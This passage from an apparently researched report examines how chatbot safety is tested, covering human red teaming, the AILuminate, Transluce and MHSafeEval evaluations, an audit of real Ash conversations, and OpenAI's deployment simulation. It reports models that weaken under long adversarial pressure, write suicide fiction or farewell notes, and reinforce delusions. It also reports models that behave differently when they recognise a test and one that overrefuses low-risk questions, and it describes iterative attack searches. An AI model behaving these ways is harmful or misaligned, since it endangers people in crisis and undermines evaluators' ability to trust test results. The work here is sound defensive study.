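The 3-point fall in the second row is about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance. On suicide and self-harm alone, the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. The institute's minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%.

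The new teen settings may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges this, and acknowledges that it did not measure how closely its raters agreed. It didn't test ChatGPT's voice mode, so its results can't be used to check GPT-Live.

The dispute over ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine showed that counting referrals is an incomplete measure of safety. In these tests, ChatGPT generally withheld instructions for self-harm, and clinicians judged much of its advice in crisis conversations to be sound. But its answers to matched prompts had become harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Before the launch, nearly every response to the 201 prompts included a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterward.

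An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app also asked a tester posing as a teenager to rate it in the App Store. Tests of the model alone could not have revealed this problem.

Fried reported in *Not safe for kids* (2026) that OpenAI disputed the method and said its larger-scale data showed that hotline resources were displayed more to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be correct, because the total number of displays can rise while the share of crisis messages that receive one falls. To settle the question, OpenAI would need to publish the share of comparable messages that received hotline resources.

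The results of a human test can depend heavily on its setup, as the dispute over parental alerts shows. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts begin only about three hours after the accounts are linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not. It stood by its conclusion, but a repeat test using only accounts linked for at least a day would be more convincing.

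### The case for human testers

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that red teaming differs from benchmarking because it can uncover kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet.

In one case study, the team played distressed users in long conversations. The roles included a bereaved person, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intended to self-harm. Microsoft was developing guidelines for this work with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. For each type of harm, the guidelines give testers a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible effects on the user, arranged by severity. Testers can then apply a common standard while still responding freely to what the chatbot writes.

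Bullwinkel and colleagues think people are especially necessary for judging how a reply might come across in different contexts, including whether it makes the reader uncomfortable. Warm replies can encourage dependence over 20 turns even if every sentence is acceptable on its own. A person who took part in the whole conversation may notice this before anyone has written a rule about it.

The Microsoft team is more optimistic about automatic grading of hate speech, which it considers a simple task for language models. This may be true of open abuse, but graders still misjudge coded insults and reclaimed slurs. The team's own advice also suggests that the task is harder than it claims. It wants people from diverse backgrounds to design the tests because the definition of harm can change with the political and cultural setting.

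Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish between users who try to provoke a harmful answer and those who receive one by accident. They think the second case is probably worse, even when the answer is the same. Common Sense Media's approach suits the second case because its testers mostly behave as ordinary teenagers might, whereas a jailbreak test would reveal little about what such users encounter.

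### No shared standard

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including the one for GPT-4, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what the results should include. They argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk would "verge on security theater," reassuring people without making them much safer.

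Crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to repeat attacks that worked easily, while some expert teams had six or seven months. Developers shared specific examples of harmful behavior in only half the exercises, and none published the full cost. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no developer withheld a model as a result.

Despite this last finding, the exercises may still have been useful, since a developer may fix a problem before release. But Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders often lack the power to block one. Common Sense Media, for example, has urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT but can't enforce that advice.

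Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, discloses that the institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. The institute keeps editorial control and lets companies comment only on factual matters. It bases its ratings on expert judgment rather than a formula, so another group could rate the same transcripts differently.

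Feffer and colleagues think developers should keep red teaming. In all six cases, it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions for each exercise, covering the version tested, the safeguards in place, the testers and their resources, the criteria for success and the plan for fixing any problems found.

Both main cases leave some of those questions unanswered. For GPT-Live, OpenAI disclosed the stage of development, the absence of system-level safeguards and the subjects tested, but not the testers' expertise, the time they had or the criteria for success. Common Sense Media gave the dates, accounts, features and models for its Claude tests, but not the size of the team.

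Even if testers disclosed everything, another team could not repeat a free-form conversation exactly, because one changed reply can alter everything that follows. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating their opening messages on fresh accounts and reporting how often each failure occurs. Microsoft's team similarly tested an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times and labeling the results by hand.

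### The strain on testers

More repetition would also expose testers to more disturbing material. To limit the harm, Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need a way to stop when the work becomes too much. Neither OpenAI's card for GPT-Live nor Common Sense Media's report on Claude mentions what support the testers had.

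Such testing can be done on a large scale. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that hundreds of Meta contractors posed as minors, sent rival chatbots prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and copied the answers into spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts.

Automation could take over much of this repetition. Ahmad and colleagues expect it to reduce the time people spend reviewing harmful content and let them concentrate on the most valuable areas. The Youth AI Safety Institute also plans to turn its human-led assessments into "repeatable, automated tests." But Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging the answers of more capable models will require more specialized knowledge, which may make expert testers harder to replace.

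## Outside tests at scale: AILuminate and Transluce

Human testers can examine only a few products at a time, and another team can't repeat their conversations exactly. Two nonprofits have tried to get around these limits with automated tests run outside the companies that make the chatbots. MLCommons, whose board includes people from universities and companies, sends chatbots single messages and turns the results into grades. Transluce, a research group in San Francisco, uses language models to play people in crisis and hold whole conversations with chatbots.

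MLCommons tests for hate speech as well as suicide and self-harm advice, but it grades one answer at a time. Transluce's evaluation covers only mental health, but its conversations are long enough for a model to detect distress early and still give a harmful answer later.

### AILuminate's common standard

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of hazard. One category is hate, and another is suicide and self-harm. The others include violent crime, weapons, defamation, privacy and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law.

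A working group open to anyone wrote the standard, which defines each hazard and explains which answers count as violations. The contributors included Röttger and Vidgen, who had worked on HateCheck, and members of the Stanford lab that tested chatbots with Common Sense Media. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia also took part. They know how these systems work, but their employers have an interest in how strict the standard is.

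OpenAI and Anthropic define self-harm differently, so readers can't tell from their system cards whose model handles it better. AILuminate makes that comparison possible by applying the same definitions, prompts and graders to both companies' models. It could also provide a separate hate result for Grok, which xAI's model cards don't include.

MLCommons releases practice prompts that developers can use to find problems, and keeps other prompts hidden so developers can't train a model on them. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can show whether it has merely learned the practice prompts. If a model failed 1% of the practice prompts and 3% of the hidden ones, MLCommons would need about 770 prompts in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

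Several language models trained as graders assess the answers together, and people rate a small percentage of the answers to check the models' accuracy. Combining graders helps if they make different mistakes. If three graders each err on 10% of answers, independently of one another, their majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three miss the same coded insult, the vote will be wrong too.

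MLCommons gives each chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. It sets the grades relative to a reference system instead of relying only on fixed pass rates. This makes the results less sensitive to how hard the prompts are, but an unchanged chatbot's grade could fall if MLCommons chose a safer reference. As in OpenAI's tests, false alarms by the graders would make the gap between a chatbot and the reference look smaller than it is.

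A five-step scale helps a company choose a chatbot, but a developer using it could miss a decline that stays within one grade. Developers still need the underlying rates to compare versions of a model.

Version 1.0 supports only US English, although MLCommons planned to add French, Chinese and Hindi. It also applies the same safety policy everywhere, which is simple and consistent but risks leaving out local targets and insults in hate speech. xAI's translated prompts probably leave these out.

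### What single messages leave out

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate can't detect harms that build up over a conversation because it tests single messages. OpenAI and Anthropic had already found much lower scores in some of their own multi-turn tests. Salmani and Lewis (2026) tracked this decline over much longer conversations, with up to 51 model replies, in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*.

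They tested three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, either for specialized medical advice or for information about building weapons. A safety classifier labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

In the short experiment, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, so the conversation branched into 2,048 paths. The researchers repeated this ten times for each model and request, and could measure every reply in the tree. The number of branches grew too quickly to do this for longer conversations, so they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request instead.

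| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A single-message test would have missed almost all of this decline. Safety began to fall by about the second reply, and most of the drop came within the first six. A test of about ten messages would have detected the decline but not its full extent.

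Later in the conversations, the classifier labeled more of the simulated user's messages safe while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the decline does not seem to come only from a more aggressive user. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions, which remain in the conversation, make further ones more likely. This evidence is not conclusive, because a message the classifier labels safe can still pursue a harmful aim.

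The study doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the user applied pressure throughout. A useful control would be a long conversation about something harmless, followed by one harmful request. If the model still refused, sustained pressure would be a better explanation than length.

The 2,500 conversations also give a precise estimate for one request, not for harmful requests in general. Neither request concerned hate speech or self-harm, and all the verdicts came from one automated classifier. A person in distress may behave very differently from a user who spends 50 messages trying to get a forbidden answer. Estimating what happens to people in distress requires simulated users who resemble them.

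### How Transluce built and checked its simulated users

Transluce published its mental health evaluation on August 31, 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, totaling over a million messages. The evaluation covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

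Transluce wrote profiles for 157 simulated users, many of them difficult edge cases. A language model played each user and responded to whatever the chatbot wrote. Because Transluce used the same profiles with different models, it could compare how those models treated similar people. Real conversations don't allow this comparison because no two are exactly alike.

If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. For a behavior that appears in 20% of 650 conversations, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The true margin would be wider because many conversations share a simulated user. More conversations with these 157 users would reduce the random error but wouldn't add new kinds of people.

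To make the simulations more realistic, Transluce needed to know how people talk to chatbots about mental health. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned user chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to revise its simulated users and published a dataset describing them.

Outside groups rarely receive this much information, and sharing it this way protects users' privacy. But Transluce depended on two of the companies it was evaluating to describe their users accurately. If a company's scan missed people who refer to suicide in slang, for example, the patterns would probably omit them too. People who use ChatGPT and Claude may also differ from those who use Grok or Meta AI.

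Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and disclosed the conditions that could affect its independence. It also released the transcripts, profiles, grading rules and more than a million grading results, so other researchers can read the conversations behind a surprising score. They can't do this for OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal tests.

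Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors. More than 30 clinical experts, from organizations including Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, helped Transluce define and validate the behaviors. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are less clear-cut and were identified by Transluce during the evaluation. Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and the anonymized data about real use.

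### What changed between older and newer models

Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. These models also connected users with human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

These results, from a test the developers did not write, support the developers' reports of progress. The choice of model still matters a lot, because the best of the newest models would have reinforced a user's delusions in roughly one conversation in 50 and the worst in more than one in three.

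Transluce could test the older models in the comparison only through their APIs. Most consumers had used these models in apps with different instructions and safeguards, so the results may not match what those people experienced.

Transluce had special access that let it compare newer models in the apps and through the APIs. It found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, the system prompt of its consumer site raised the model's self-harm score from 63% to 90%. Both results could be right, because Anthropic's score requires a whole conversation to meet many criteria at once, while Transluce scored individual behaviors and studied several companies' apps.

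The newer models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user's own death. Some also helped write farewell notes. Transluce observed that many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task.

Developers can't solve this by having models refuse all fiction about suicide, because novelists and bereaved people have good reasons to write it. The model has to use the rest of the conversation to detect when the writer may be in danger. A useful test would give it the same writing request from a user in crisis and from a novelist, then check both responses for harm and over-refusal.

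A response that includes a hotline number can still be harmful. Axios reported that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appeared in the same response, so a model might urge a user to seek support while supplying the harmful material. Older models more often gave the material without that advice. Transluce scores each behavior separately, so it can record both the improvement and the remaining harm, whereas counting referrals would capture only the improvement.

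Common Sense Media's human testers had found a similar weakness in Claude about six months earlier, when it wrote harmful material presented as fiction. Transluce's work added evidence that other companies' models have the same problem, and made it possible to measure how often it occurs with a given set of users.

Other outside tests also suggest that models handle obvious danger better than subtle danger. In May, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) described clinician-led tests of six models by the company Mpathic. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly. Referrals may also still be too rare, even though Transluce found them becoming more common. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research that found chatbots good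 at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to resources.

### Estimating a rate and searching for failures

Transluce's simulated users can produce a rate because the researchers chose the profiles before counting the outcomes. The rate describes those 157 simulated users, and how well it applies to real people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them. Researchers can also use simulated users to search for failures, changing the approach until one works. A search can find more problems, but its success rate measures how often repeated attempts lead to a failure rather than how often failures occur across a fixed set of users.

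*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) builds such a search for chatbots acting as counselors. It combines seven categories of harm, such as gaslighting, blaming and encouraging dependence, with four roles the chatbot can play, giving 28 kinds of harmful behavior. The roles depend on whether the chatbot or the user starts the harmful exchange, and on whether the chatbot contributes directly or indirectly. A search for forbidden words would miss many of the 28 behaviors.

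For each kind of harm, a language model plays a client based on one of 58 psychological profiles and talks to the chatbot for up to ten turns. A judge rates the harm from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 2, another step rewrites the client's approach using the judge's comments, and the conversation starts again, for up to five rounds. The system keeps the most severe conversation for each kind of harm, which steers the search toward many different failures instead of repeats of an easy one.

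The search succeeded in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases across eight models. For most models, the success rate was at or near 100% when the target behavior was encouraging dependence, gaslighting or treating normal emotions as disorders. Abusive language and false statements were harder to elicit.

The simulated client was trying to cause a failure and could try again, so these figures do not mean that more than 90% of counseling conversations are harmful. If five independent attempts each had a 39% chance of causing a failure, at least one would do so about 92% of the time. A rating of 2 out of 5 also counts as a failure, so the total can include fairly mild harm.

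Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of acceptable conversations. A chatbot that never did anything harmful would still appear to fail in 41% of five-attempt searches:

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 0.41

The problem could be worse in practice, because the search uses the judge's comments to decide what to try next and so may favor approaches the judge tends to misread. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played the client, rewrote the approach and judged the results. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between its judgments and people's. The rates would still be more convincing if a different grader or a clinician checked the successful attacks.

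Searches of this kind automate some of what red teamers do, such as varying the approach, responding to what the model writes and continuing after a failed attempt. Developers can add the model failures these searches find to their fixed tests, as they do with red teamers' findings.

### What people still supply

Simulation produces far more conversations than people could. At 20 minutes each, Transluce's 50,000 conversations would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Simulation also spares testers from acting out a crisis hundreds of times. But people still have to decide what to count, whether the simulated users are believable, and what to do about cases that the grading rules don't cover.

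The choice of behaviors can change which model looks safest. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and found that the rankings changed with the weighting. For example, if one model shows good behavior 75% of the time and avoids bad behavior 50% of the time, while another scores 65% on both, the second is ahead when both scores count equally. The first is ahead when good behavior counts three times as much. Scoring more conversations would not show which weighting is right.

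People also need to check automated judges, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test using simulated teenagers, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three clinicians reading each one independently. The automated judge matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of 612 verdicts, but most of those verdicts were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all. On the 58 verdicts about how well the chatbot had met an applicable criterion, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is reasonable for a difficult judgment but much less impressive than 91% sounds.

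Before seeing the judge's verdicts, the clinicians also rated how realistic the simulated teenagers were. Judging realism is hard to automate because a language model may rate another model's writing as natural when a clinician would not. *PatientAct* (2026) compared simulated therapy clients using both human reviewers and an automated judge, and concluded that automatic evaluation alone was insufficient. It also found that a detailed profile greatly improved a client's realism, and that changing the client's state during the conversation could not make up for a shallow profile.

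The best check on simulated users is whether they predict a chatbot's failures with real users. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) offers some evidence that they can. The researchers trained one model to imitate users of a mental health support chatbot and another to tell the imitations from real users. After three rounds of training, the second model was much worse at telling them apart. Across versions of the chatbot, failure rates with simulated users correlated strongly with failure rates with real users.

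A strong correlation is enough to rank versions, but it doesn't guarantee that the rates are right. If three chatbots failed with 2%, 4% and 6% of real users and with 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated ones, the correlation would be perfect, but every simulated rate would be five times the real one. Simulated users are therefore more useful for comparing a new model with the last one than for estimating how many people it will harm.

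Researchers may also learn of unusual cases outside planned tests. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that during the research, a friend shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. In it, Claude had predicted how Schwettmann might react. A simulated user could reproduce this situation once a researcher had described it, but a researcher working from a list of common warning signs might never think of it. Schwettmann argued that developers need to anticipate such edge cases because no model will be perfect.

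Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026 and adapt them to other subjects, potentially including eating disorders, manipulation and political persuasion. Axios did not list hate speech among the examples. A similar test for hate could place a chatbot in long group discussions that gradually become hostile. This would be closer to the conditions in which Grok failed than AILuminate's single messages are. People from the targeted groups would need to write the simulated users' profiles and check the judges, because a simulated user can't use a coded insult that neither its profile nor its model contains.

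Some researchers have gone back to real conversations. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that researcher Jared Moore decided after an earlier study that simulations weren't enough. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) then developed DelusionEval, which gives models messages from real transcripts, along with the preceding conversation, and evaluates the replies. The user's messages are authentic, but they were written in response to a different model, so they can't adapt to the new model's replies in the way that makes simulated users valuable.

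## An audit of 20,000 real conversations: do test scores predict failures in use?

DelusionEval uses real people's messages, but those people never saw the replies it grades. Measuring how often a chatbot fails in use requires examining the replies that users received. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) examined such replies from Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, and compared the results with Ash's scores on four published tests.

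Four of the paper's six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. The company could read conversations that outsiders can't, but it has a commercial interest in a low failure rate.

Ash has two layers of protection. The first is the chatbot itself, a language model trained on psychotherapy data and experts' annotations, which should offer crisis resources when it detects a risk. The second is a separate system that checks only the user's messages. Its first stage flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then screens out false alarms. If this system confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot more closely for up to five turns.

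### Ash's test scores

The researchers gave the four tests to Ash and to several OpenAI models, repeating each prompt 100 times, and GPT-4o graded the responses. They tested Ash's chatbot without the separate classifier system.

| Test | What the grader counted | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% |
| 10 prompts about suicide and self-harm | Harmful answers | 0.4% | 12.0% | 44.0% |
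| The same 10, after the user gives an innocent reason | Harmful answers | 10.0% | 13.0% | 54.0% |
| Plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Unsafe answers | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Two scripted conversations that try to get past safeguards | Unsafe answers | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.30% |

(The table leaves out GPT-5.2 because its percentages don't match the paper's own significance tests. In the third row, the paper gives it 23%, which should produce a chi-square statistic of about 60 against Ash's 10%. The paper prints 570.)

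The last two tests are saturated. The first counts direct answers, not failures, although the paper's abstract uses the 11.3% as the top of Ash's range for "enabling or harmful content." Clinicians had sorted the 30 questions by risk, and almost none of Ash's direct answers were to questions in the two highest-risk groups. Many were to questions where a direct answer is usually right, such as how to help a suicidal friend.

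Ash may be too cautious. It directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, most of which asked for statistics. The OpenAI models answered all of them.

### How the audit worked

The researchers randomly selected 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. They used a language model, adjusted to match psychologists' ratings, to check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury (hurting oneself without wanting to die).

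When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier system had missed, two clinical psychologists read it. They decided whether it contained a risk and, if so, whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. They agreed on 97% of cases, and a third psychologist settled the rest.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags needed from the judge | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | – |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
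| Of these, caught by the classifier system | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier system, with a risk that psychologists confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, no crisis resources from the chatbot | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 risky conversations that the classifier system missed, so having two layers helped. One user had invented a private code of symbols and colors, which no test written in advance could have included, to describe self-harm and how close they were to acting. Messages written only in this code did not trigger the classifier system, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help.

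All three failures involved non-suicidal self-injury. In one, the user's last message contained an abbreviation that might have meant self-harm. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, it helped the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later thanked it. The last two replies may have been reasonable.

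Like other counts of referrals, the audit could pass harmful replies. The banner alone was enough to pass the 456 conversations that the classifier system had caught, and the psychologists did not read them.

Stamatis and colleagues found far higher failure rates on the tests than in real use, but the two rates measure different things. The tests checked whether the chatbot alone gave direct or harmful answers, while the audit checked whether the whole product failed to offer help. A fairer comparison would apply the same grading rules and safeguards to both sets of conversations.

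### Three failures out of how many?

The failure rate depends on which conversations are in the denominator:

- Three failures in all 20,000 conversations is 0.015%. Most of those conversations gave Ash no opportunity to fail in this way.
- Three in the 800 that the judge flagged is 0.375%, which the paper rounds to 0.38%. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800.
- Three in the remaining 536 is 0.56%, assuming the classifier system was right about all 456 conversations it caught. This is closest to the usual meaning of a false negative rate, the share of real cases that a system misses.

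With only three failures, all of these rates are imprecise. By an exact 95% method, a count of three could plausibly come from a long-run average of about 0.62 to 8.77 failures. That puts the rate between 0.08% and 1.1% among the 800 flagged conversations, and between about 3 and 44 per 100,000 across all conversations. The usual 95% margin formula is unsuitable here because it gives a range of −0.05% to 0.80%, and a rate can't be negative. The audit found no missed suicide risk, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be up to 15 per 100,000 conversations.

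These margins account only for chance variation. The audit could not count failures that the judge missed, so the paper calls its estimate a lower bound. If the judge caught 90% of the risky conversations, the total would be about 596 rather than 536, and the judge would have missed about 60. If users in 10 of those 60 conversations received no crisis resources, there would be 13 failures rather than 3.

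The judge, the chatbot and part of the classifier system are all language models, so if one misses a hint, the others may well miss it too. Psychologists can look for such cases by reading a random sample of the conversations the judge did not flag, but it takes a large sample to rule them out. If they read 600 and found no failures, the 19,200 unflagged conversations could still include up to about 96 failures.

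The stricter flagging rule in December probably made the judge miss more real cases. It cut the share of reviewed conversations with no risk from 84% to 49%, which saved the psychologists time, but it could also have kept real cases from reaching them. The zero result in December is therefore weak evidence that Ash had improved.

### Small percentages of a very large population

Ash's users chose a mental health app. ChatGPT's users mostly want other things, but there are far more of them. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to more than 800 million weekly users, and got 1.2 million people. By the same calculation, the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania came to 560,000. (The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.)

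Multiplying the 1.2 million by a test score would not show how many users are harmed each week. OpenAI's updated model failed 9% of hard self-harm prompts in October 2025, but OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty, so the resulting figure of 108,000 would be meaningless. The score also counts replies rather than people, and some inadequate replies do no harm.

The 1.2 million figure is uncertain because rare events are hard to detect accurately. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than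 sick ones.

### Hard prompts compared with real use

OpenAI has since published failure rates from both hard tests and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered only model versions that reason before answering, and used a language model to grade one reply in each conversation.

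| Model | Hate: failures on hard prompts | Hate: failures per 100,000 replies in use | Self-harm: failures on hard prompts | Self-harm: failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 failed half as often as GPT-5 on the hard hate prompts, but in use it failed more than three times as often. GPT-5's failure rate was about 1,000 times higher on the test than in use, and GPT-5.4's was about 150 times higher, so no fixed factor could convert one rate into the other.

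The hard hate prompts correctly predicted whether each new model would do better or worse than the last. For self-harm, the changes in real use are too small to show whether the prompts predicted them. GPT-5.2's rate corresponds to about 10 failures in 200,000 conversations and GPT-5.4's to about 26 in 700,000, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across nine categories of disallowed content, there were 13 cases in which the real failure rate changed by at least half from one model to the next. The hard prompts predicted the direction of 7 of those changes, about as many as random guessing would.

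The failure rates in use are very low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with hate or self-harm. If 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, GPT-5's 5.6 failures per 100,000 would be about 11% of them. This 11% is probably too high, because it is worse than GPT-5's score on the hard prompts. The 50 and the 5.6 come from different traffic, and a grader that wrongly flagged one ordinary reply in 20,000 would add 5 false failures per 100,000. Still, a very low rate across all traffic does not mean that people in distress rarely get bad answers.

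### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams and colleagues use the real conversations to forecast failures, a method they call deployment simulation. They take a recent conversation, remove the old model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. They choose conversations at random rather than for their difficulty, so the share of bad replies directly estimates the failure rate in use.

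The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes, but its estimates of the rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000, when the actual rate was 39.0, and 5.5 self-harm failures, when the actual rate was 3.7. For replies that encouraged emotional reliance, it forecast 10.6, a third of the actual 32.1. In a statistical test the researchers had specified in advance, its forecasts were not better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

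The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a new model that gradually leads a user into danger. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The company still recommends red teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

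Outsiders can do something similar with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' tests, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

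### When a model recognizes a test

Replaying real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

However, the traditional tests covered deception, cheating, coding and mathematics. Many had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions. Hate and self-harm tests could be much harder to recognize. Newer models may also detect replays, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did with coding tasks.

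Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the answer. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 models with downloadable weights. Of these, 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance, but even the best scored only 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing how harmful requests were framed had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, and in some cases raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points. (At the usual 5% level, about 7 of 140 would be significant by chance.)

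Nayan and colleagues argue that test scores therefore overstate safety in use, but not all their results support this. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 points when the request was hypothetical, so a test full of hypothetical questions could make a model look less safe than it is. A hypothetical framing also changes the request itself, and a model may comply because the request seems less serious rather than because it resembles a test.

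None of this measures how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its answers to people in distress or to requests for hate speech. A developer could measure this by taking real conversations on these subjects, adding signs of a test to half of them without changing the requests, and comparing the replies.

### Monitoring after release

Stamatis and colleagues want developers to keep checking their products in use instead of certifying them once. Williams and colleagues' data supports this. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next. (Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.)

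Monitoring can also find problems nobody is testing for, but only if the developer looks for them. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. OpenAI has since described language models that review millions of conversations and find problems, including some that users don't seem to notice.

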